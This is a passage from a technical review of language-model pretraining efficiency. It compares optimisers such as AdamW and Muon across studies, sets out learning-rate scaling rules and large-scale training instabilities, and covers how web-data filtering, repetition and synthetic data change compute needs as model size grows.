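*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) provides the most detailed evidence of a shrinking gain. It compares AdamW with ten other optimisers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, each trained on one to eight times the compute-optimal number of tokens.

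For each optimiser, the study changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change helped. It ran this full search for six combinations of model size and data. For six more, it re-tuned only the hyperparameters whose best value had shifted, and for the largest models it extrapolated settings from a fitted formula. A full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters lowered the loss by no more than 0.003 compared with the formula's settings.

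Poorly tuned baselines explained many of the earlier claims that new optimisers speed up training. A widely copied recipe, based on GPT-3, trains a 100-million-parameter model with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Changing only the peak learning rate made AdamW about twice as fast. Several papers had used this recipe as their baseline and reported that a new optimiser doubled the speed.

No optimiser achieved more than a 1.4 times speedup over a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, all work on whole matrices. SOAP rotates the gradients to a better set of axes and applies Adam's rule there. The speedup from these matrix-based optimisers was largest at 130 million parameters and only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At 1.2 billion, Muon averaged 67.0% on ten benchmarks and AdamW averaged 67.2%. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than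 AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters. They found that every optimiser needs weight decay and a learning rate that falls almost to zero, and that poorly chosen settings can reverse the ranking of optimisers. At 720 million parameters, the best optimisers they tested were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of the gradients to AdamW, and MARS, which reduces noise in the gradients. Muon did well at every size with weight decay, but without it fell behind as models grew.

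Wen and colleagues attribute the different ranking mainly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues used about 0.02 or 0.1 million tokens per batch in their most heavily tuned runs, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. Gradients are noisier in small batches, which favours methods that average out noise. Batch size can't explain the results at 720 million parameters, where the batches held 1 million tokens. For those results, Wen and colleagues point to learning rates that they consider too low.

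The two studies also contradict each other on SOAP, whose lead over AdamW grew with longer training in one and disappeared in the other. Semenov and colleagues mostly tuned on runs of roughly compute-optimal length and reused the settings for longer ones, which may have hurt SOAP's results.

### Carrying a learning rate to a wider model

Tuning a large model directly is too expensive, so developers tune a small one and need rules for adjusting its settings to suit the large one. The best-known rules are the maximal update parameterisation (muP), which Yang and Hu proposed in 2021. Under muP, each training step should change a layer's outputs by an amount that doesn't depend on the layer's width.

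With AdamW, the learning rate η has to be proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to a layer, to keep the change in the layer's outputs at each step constant as the layer widens. Each output is a sum over the inputs, Σ w_j x_j, and AdamW moves every weight w_j by roughly η, however wide the layer is. These moves all push the output in the same direction, so the n changes add up instead of cancelling. The output therefore changes by about η · n · |x|, where |x| is the typical size of an input.

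Muon needs a different learning-rate rule. Every singular value of orth(M) is 1, so a step changes the layer's output by at most η times the length of its input, at any width. For a square matrix, the learning rate can therefore stay the same as width grows. For other shapes, it is proportional to the square root of the ratio of outputs to inputs.

Weight decay also needs adjusting. Qiu and colleagues found that the best fraction of each weight to remove at each step, ηλ, is roughly proportional to 1/n for all the optimisers they tested. AdamW's η already falls at that rate, so λ can stay fixed, but Muon's η stays fixed, so λ has to fall instead.

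Suppose a developer has tuned a model of width 512 and wants to train one of width 4,096. For the square matrices inside the network, the rules give these settings:

| | AdamW, width 512 | AdamW, width 4,096 | Muon, width 512 | Muon, width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Weight decay λ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0125 |
| Fraction removed per step, ηλ | 0.0004 | 0.00005 | 0.002 | 0.00025 |

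Applying AdamW's learning-rate rule to Muon would make the wide model's steps eight times too small. Changing nothing would make Muon's weight decay eight times too strong.

The derivation of muP assumes that the number of training steps stays the same as the model gets wider, which is not how developers train large models. Qiu and colleagues cite larger experiments in which muP set AdamW's learning rate considerably too high. They suggest fitting a correction when the width changes by more than about tenfold.

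### Why the estimates differ

Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimiser on a model with 190 million parameters, then used scaling rules to set the hyperparameters of larger ones. Muon, SOAP and a related method, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. The gain shrank rapidly as models grew if the researchers kept the learning rate and weight decay the same at every size. When they instead divided both of Muon's settings by the model's width, which suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at the largest size.

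| | Wen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 190 million to 1.4 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 to 160 | 20 |
| Tokens per batch | at least 0.4 million | 0.12 million |
| Settings for the largest models | formula fitted to 12 tuned combinations | scaling rules applied to one tuned model |
| Muon's gain at the largest size | about 1.1 | about 1.4 |

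The two studies cover the same range of model sizes, despite the difference in parameter counts. Qiu and colleagues copied the widths and depths of the earlier study, and the embedding tables account for the higher counts.

The differences in tokens and batch size don't explain the gap either. Wen and colleagues found that the gain rises with longer training, and Muon tends to do better with larger batches, so both differences should have raised their estimate.

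Wen and colleagues re-tuned AdamW's weight decay as models grew but kept Muon's fixed, because one value had come within 0.0064 of the best loss in all six combinations they tested first. Under Qiu and colleagues' rule, Muon's weight decay should have fallen to a third of its initial value between the smallest and largest models, though re-tuning the learning rate may have compensated for part of the error.

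Under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, 1.1-fold and 1.4-fold gains differ by only about 0.018 in loss for a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 193 billion tokens. A loss tolerance of 0.0064 corresponds to about 8% of the training tokens, almost as much as the entire gain Wen and colleagues measured at that size.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. It replaced weight decay with Hyperball, which fixes the overall size of each parameter matrix and of each update. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon again gained about 10% over AdamW, but Muon with Hyperball gained 20 to 30%, and the gain grew with longer training. With Hyperball, the best learning rate varied by a factor of 1.4 across widths and depths, instead of 2 to 4.

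A well-tuned Muon therefore most likely gives a gain of 1.2 to 1.4 times at around a billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues argue more convincingly that the gain need not shrink within this range of model sizes. In their larger models, doubling or halving the learning rate or weight decay never helped, for AdamW or its rivals. But their widest model is only three times as wide as their narrowest, which is too small a range to predict what happens in a model with a hundred times as many parameters.

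Gains reported for variants of Muon also need checking against a well-tuned baseline. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a variant that scales weight decay differently. Properly tuning ordinary Muon's learning rate and weight decay left only 7 to 10% of the variant's apparent gain. The remaining gain grew with model size, but the trend is based on only three sizes, the largest with 94 million parameters.

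A lower pretraining loss may also not lead to a better model after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon. In larger models, AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter. This is a concern because developers overtrain most models before fine-tuning them.

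### Muon in large models

The largest published comparison comes from NVIDIA. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained two mixture-of-experts models, one with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) on 3 trillion tokens and one with 72 billion (8 billion active) on 1 trillion. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW in both, but at the larger size the Muon run used twice as many tokens per batch as the AdamW run.

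| | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 54.5 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Programming, average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics, average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |

These results show that Muon still helps at this scale, contrary to the prediction for 7 billion parameters. How much it helps is unclear because Khona and colleagues give no compute-equivalent gain. They also set Muon's learning rate by matching the average size of its updates to AdamW's, a method that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect. The standard batch in Khona and colleagues' experiments was very large, at 25 million tokens, which may have put AdamW at a disadvantage.

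Muon may help most with large batches. It trained well with up to 100 million tokens per batch, while AdamW got worse. Larger batches let a developer spread the work over more chips and finish sooner, even if the total number of operations stays the same.

Wen, Dang and colleagues also trained a dense 8-billion-parameter model on 159 billion tokens, and its loss was 0.04 lower with Muon and Hyperball than with AdamW. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, AdamW would need about 1.7 times as many tokens to close that gap. The AdamW baseline was probably weak, because the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand and the gain is larger than in any of the carefully tuned comparisons.

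Several leading open models now use Muon for most of their parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, DeepSeek's V4 models and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. *DeepSeek-V4* cites faster convergence and better stability as the reasons. Adoption by companies with large budgets is a good sign, but it doesn't show how large the gain is, because none of them has published an AdamW version of its final model.

The Qwen team's experiments show that outdated settings can make a large model perform worse. The team fitted a new formula for the learning rate and batch size to small models, then tested it on a model with 156 billion parameters, 7 billion of them active. Compared with the previous generation's recipe, the formula doubled the batch size and raised the learning rate from 0.00068 to 0.00176. The new settings lowered the loss by 0.008 and raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 56.4% to 60.6%.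 Changing the learning rate by a factor of 1.4 in either direction made almost no difference to the loss, so the formula's learning rate only had to be roughly right.

### Failures that appear only at large size

A method can work well in small models and still destabilise a large training run. The loss may spike (jump suddenly), or it may rise and never recover. A method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient saves about 9% of the compute, and repeating a tenth of the run would cancel that saving.

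A fault in the reference code for the optimiser SOAP did more harm in a larger model. The code recalculates SOAP's rotated axes only every ten steps or so, and leaves out the current gradient when it does. Khona and colleagues saw the loss oscillate and then settle down in a model with 621 million parameters, but the same fault made training diverge in one with 8 billion. Recalculating the axes at every step, with the current gradient included, solved the problem.

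When Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon, the query-key scores in attention grew too large. Attention weights depend exponentially on these scores, so two tokens with scores of 1 and 0.9 get weights of about 52% and 48%, but if the scores grow to 100 and 90, the first token gets more than 99.99%. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes how the largest score can rise steadily during training until attention is too concentrated and gradients spike. The small models in that study did not have this problem.

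Moonshot's remedy is called QK-Clip. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another model trained with Muon, explains how it works. After an update, the training program checks the largest score in each attention head. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program shrinks the matrices that produce that head's queries and keys. The threshold for Kimi K2 was 100, so a head with a score of 400 would need its scores cut to a quarter, which the program can do by halving both matrices.

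High attention scores are not always harmful. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores of about 4,800 in a finished 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which hardly changed during further training. Clipping them made the results worse. DeepSeek avoids clipping by normalising the queries and keys, which keeps the scores from growing without limit.

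Muon's approximation of orth(M) may also become less accurate in large models, because it works poorly on directions whose strength is close to zero. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) tracks these strengths in models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most layers they fall slowly, in proportion to model size to the power −0.25, but in some late layers the exponent reaches −0.96. In a model 1,000 times larger, the strengths would be about 6 times smaller in most layers and up to 760 times smaller in some late ones. Developers can compensate by using more repetitions or better coefficients, and DeepSeek-V4 uses ten repetitions.

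Researchers can provoke some of these failures with little compute. Wortsman and colleagues observed in 2023 that small models show the same instabilities as large ones when the learning rate is too high. The Qwen team used high learning rates to stress-test a 25-billion-parameter model with 3 billion active parameters. They held the learning rate at two or four times the best value, without the usual decay, and counted the steps on which the loss rose more than 0.1 above its recent median.

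At twice the best learning rate, the previous design had 4.3 spikes per 10,000 steps with AdamW and 0.2 with Muon. At four times the best rate, it had 183 spikes per 10,000 steps with AdamW, and none with Muon and added gates that limit how much each layer reads from earlier ones. The full-scale training run of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next used both Muon and the gates and had no spikes.

Muon was more stable than AdamW in this test but needed a special fix in Kimi K2, so its stability depends on the rest of the design. A high learning rate doesn't reproduce every effect of model size. For example, it may not reveal the weak directions in late layers, so developers have to measure those in models of several sizes.

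## Training data: gains from filtering and how they change with compute

Better training text can save small models far more compute than a better optimiser can. It can reduce the compute they need by a factor of ten or more, because much of the web is poor material to learn from. But the more compute a developer has for a given amount of text, the less it helps to discard any of it.

### How developers filter web text

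Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers usually clean it in two steps. They first use simple rules to remove pages that are in the wrong language, repeat the same lines or lack common words such as "the" and "of". They then score the remaining pages with a classifier, a small model trained on examples of good and bad text, and keep the highest-scoring ones.

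Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much of a Common Crawl sample survives some standard filters.

| Filter | Share of text kept |
|---|---|
| English pages only | 28.2% |
| No heavily repetitive pages | 45.3% |
| Only pages with common English words | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb (all of these rules and some similar ones) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then removal of duplicates and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

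Filtering helps most when training compute is limited. A short training run covers only a fraction of the web, so the developer can choose the best fraction. A small model also has little room for facts. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the example of a Premier League football result, which may be worth including in a frontier model's training data but takes up capacity that a small model needs for reasoning.

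### The Phi models

Microsoft's Phi models were the best-known early example of gains from filtering. To build the first, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (*Textbooks Are All You Need*, 2023) had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code files by their educational value for a beginner. They trained a classifier on the ratings and used it to cut over 35 billion tokens of code to about 6 billion. A 350-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered code levelled off at 12.2% on HumanEval, a programming test, after about 200 billion training tokens. A model of the same design trained on the filtered code reached 17.7% after about 75 billion.

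The finished model, phi-1, has 1.3 billion parameters and was also trained on textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It scored 50.6% on HumanEval, while StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, scored 33.6%. But phi-1 scored only 29% before its last stage of training, which used short exercises in the same format as HumanEval's questions. Much of its lead therefore came from training on this kind of task.

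Later work found that some Phi scores were too high. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems that match the GSM8K benchmark in style and difficulty. Phi models of almost every size did worse on the new problems, which suggests that their training text included GSM8K questions or close imitations. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, dropped by 6%. But it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model 25 times larger, so most of its score reflected real ability.

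*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, and an improved method for removing test questions from its training data. The team also tested Phi-4 on mathematics competitions held after they had collected that data, and it beat much larger models.

Better data did little to improve factual recall. Phi-4 has the same size and nearly the same design as the largest Phi-3 model. Before fine-tuning, it scored 10.3 points higher on MMLU-Pro and 8.9 points higher in competition mathematics, but 0.7 points lower on TriviaQA, which tests recall, even though it was trained on about twice as many tokens.

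The Phi-3 results were also an early hint that the best training data depends on model size. With nearly the same training data, scores on some benchmarks improved much less from 7 to 14 billion parameters than from 3.8 to 7 billion. The developers suggested that their data mix might not yet suit the 14-billion-parameter model.

### Data and model changes from 2019 to 2025

Patel and Han directly compared progress from model recipes with progress from training data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public text collection, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models using combinations of recipe and text collection at budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Loss would have been an unfair measure because a model does best on text that resembles its training data.

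At 10¹⁹ FLOP, data changes alone raised efficiency 12.0-fold and model changes alone raised it 3.7-fold, which would multiply to a 44-fold gain. But when Patel and Han changed both at once, efficiency rose only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Efficiency at a fixed budget therefore doubled about every 18 months, compared with the 13 months that the separate gains would imply.

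The comparison probably undervalues model changes. The runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale or on long texts, and the scores don't account for more efficient inference. Patel and Han tuned mainly the learning rate, so they think the recipe gains are more uncertain than their error bars indicate. They think model changes mattered mainly because they made larger runs possible, by preventing training failures and fitting more computation into the available memory and time. They also expect data quality to matter less in larger models, which have spare capacity.

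The measured gain from data also depends on the choice of tests. Models trained on The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents and legal opinions, scored lower than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests use general questions in ordinary English. Beren had argued earlier, in an essay discussed on LessWrong, that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from choosing data that resembles benchmark tasks. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that their study measured gains in loss, whose relation to task scores is poorly understood. Patel and Han measured the 12-fold gain from data in task scores, so it is not directly comparable with the gains in Gundlach's study.

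### When unfiltered text wins

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) warned in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that the right filter depends on the compute budget. They trained models to match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million pairs. When a model trained on 128 million pairs in total, counting repeats, keeping only the best 10% of the pool raised average accuracy by 7.5 points. Beyond a total of 450 million pairs, when the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, the unfiltered pool gave better results. After four repetitions, the best tenth of the data was already less useful than new pairs of clearly lower quality.

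Mohri and colleagues found the same reversal in language models. They drew random samples of 0.67 to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl. They then trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of these samples, often repeating the text many times. They measured loss on cleaned web pages, educational pages and synthetic text, so the test did not favour raw web pages.

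Unfiltered text gives a lower loss than filtered text only when the model is large enough and trained for long enough. On the smallest sample, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. The 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of this for most of the filters. An 80-million-parameter model did better without the RefinedWeb filter on the smallest sample, but not on the largest.

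The reason is that training repeats the filtered text more often. RefinedWeb's filter keeps only 87 million of the 670 million tokens in the smallest sample, so a training run of 10 billion tokens goes through the filtered text about 115 times, compared with 15 times for the unfiltered sample. By the hundredth pass, the model learns little more from the filtered text, while the rejected pages still contain words and facts it has rarely seen.

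A small model can't benefit from this variety because the junk competes for its capacity. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that has room for r patterns. If the data contains more than r, the model keeps the strongest ones, and its extra error is the sum of the squared strengths of the patterns it drops. Junk can therefore displace useful patterns in a small model, but it does no harm in a model with room for all the patterns.

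Even very low-quality text did little harm to large models. Mohri and colleagues added pages with their words shuffled to the training data. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled pages than without them, unless they outnumbered the real pages eight to one. Plausible false statements would be more harmful, but they seem to be rare. In a small check on four academic subjects, passages that supported the correct answer to an exam question were more than ten times as common as passages that contradicted it.

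### Showing good pages more often

Developers can also keep the weaker pages and show the better ones more often. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, tried to predict the best mix. In the simplest version of their formula, what a model learns from a document in T passes is

I(1 − e^(−λT)),

where I is the information in the document and λ rises with model size. If λ were 0.5 for a small model and 1 for a large one, four passes would extract 86% and 98% of the information. The large model would gain almost nothing from a fifth pass and would do better with new text.

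The table shows how much of the training text should come from the best 5% of a 500-billion-token source, according to the full formula.

| Model size | 300 billion training tokens | 1 trillion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 76% | 50% |
| 1.8 billion | 62% | 49% |
| 7 billion | 55% | 40% |

Larger models and longer training runs need more varied text, but the largest run in the table still draws 78% of its text from the best fifth of the source and almost none from the bottom 60%.

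The formula predicted losses for models of up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%. But the losses from different mixes often differ by little more than that. For 25 new mixes at 1.2 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual loss was only 0.76. The percentages are therefore rough, though the trend fits the results of Mohri and colleagues.

### Why filtering still pays today

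The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises quickly with the amount of text available. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text needed about one pass through the 0.67-billion-token sample to beat a model trained on the RefinedWeb version, but about ten passes through the 10-billion-token sample. The larger sample has 15 times as much text but required about 150 times as much compute, roughly 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP instead of 4 × 10¹⁸.

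For a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, they forecast that training on unfiltered text would start to beat training on RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOP. They estimate that current frontier pretraining uses about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast that it will reach 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

They reached 10³⁰ in two ways, which imply very different model sizes. With 600 training tokens per parameter, that budget would train a dense model with about 17 trillion parameters on 42 passes through the collection. With four passes, it would train one with about 170 trillion parameters. The collection is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample they tested. The forecast is good evidence that the crossing point is far off, but not of its exact location.

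There is still enough clean text for filtering to be worthwhile. RefinedWeb's rules would keep about 31 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens, nearly enough to supply DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 32 trillion training tokens without repetition. DCLM-Baseline has only 3.8 trillion, so the same run would need more than eight passes over it. A developer with that much compute should probably still filter, but more loosely than DCLM-Baseline does.

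Small models can benefit from strict filtering even if some of the text has to be repeated. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compares German models trained on repeated high-quality text with models trained on randomly selected pages. A model with 350 million parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens of high-quality text, gave better answers after fine-tuning than one with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens from random pages, and took about 30% less compute to train.

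For a fixed supply of text, the gain from filtering shrinks as compute rises and eventually falls below 1, meaning that filtering hurts. Mohri and colleagues tested only dense models, used no synthetic data, and kept the data mix fixed during training. Their sample predates 2023, and the web contained less AI-generated text then.

### Choosing data with small models

Developers usually pick training data by testing candidates on small models. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works in *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text collections, with 100 tokens per parameter.

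In about 80% of pairs of data collections, the one that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The smaller run takes about 2% of the compute of the larger one. Fitting scaling laws to several model sizes, by any of eight methods, did not predict the better collection more accurately for the same compute.

The results depend heavily on what researchers measure. Models this small fail nearly every programming problem, so their scores hardly differ. Magnusson and colleagues got clearer results by measuring the probability a model gave to the correct answer. With this measure, 0.01% of the compute was enough to pick the better collection more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval.

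The learning rate also affects how closely small models' rankings match those of larger models. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that for small models with about 70 to 125 million parameters, the correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates but above 0.92 at much lower ones.

These tests can still miss the effect of repetition. A small run may use each clean page once, while the full run will use it ten times. Developers can account for this by shrinking the supply of text along with the model, as Mohri et al. and Liu et al. did.

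### Synthetic data at different sizes

If clean text runs short, developers can have a model write more. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on web pages, web pages rewritten by a 7-billion-parameter model, newly written textbooks, and mixtures of these.

Mixtures worked best. In longer training runs, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. An earlier Phi model showed a similar pattern. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that versions with 1.3 billion parameters scored 17.2% on HumanEval with filtered web data, 34.1% with synthetic data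 and 41.4% with both.

The speed-up of 5 to 10 times is relative to unfiltered Common Crawl, so ordinary filtering might also provide part of it. It also leaves out the compute used to generate the synthetic text. A 7-billion-parameter model uses about 14 billion FLOP to generate each token, and training a 1-billion-parameter model takes 6 billion FLOP per token. If a third of the training text is synthetic and the developer uses it only once, generating it adds nearly 80% to the training compute. If the model being trained had 100 billion parameters, it would add less than 1%.

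Evidence is mixed on how the benefit of synthetic text changes with model size. Kang and colleagues found that larger models did slightly better with one third rewritten text than with two thirds, and that the advantage of adding textbooks shrank as models grew. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from a company that sells data curation, reports that its rewritten text beat a rival synthetic dataset by 3.1 points at 1 billion parameters, 2.0 at 3 billion and 2.6 at 8 billion, with no clear trend.

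Kang and colleagues found that training worked best when about 30% of the data was rewritten text, whereas most of Phi-4's training data is synthetic. They measured loss on ordinary text, while Phi-4's developers mainly wanted reasoning ability, so the best share may depend on the goal. Kang and colleagues also caution that their results need checking in models with more than 100 billion parameters.
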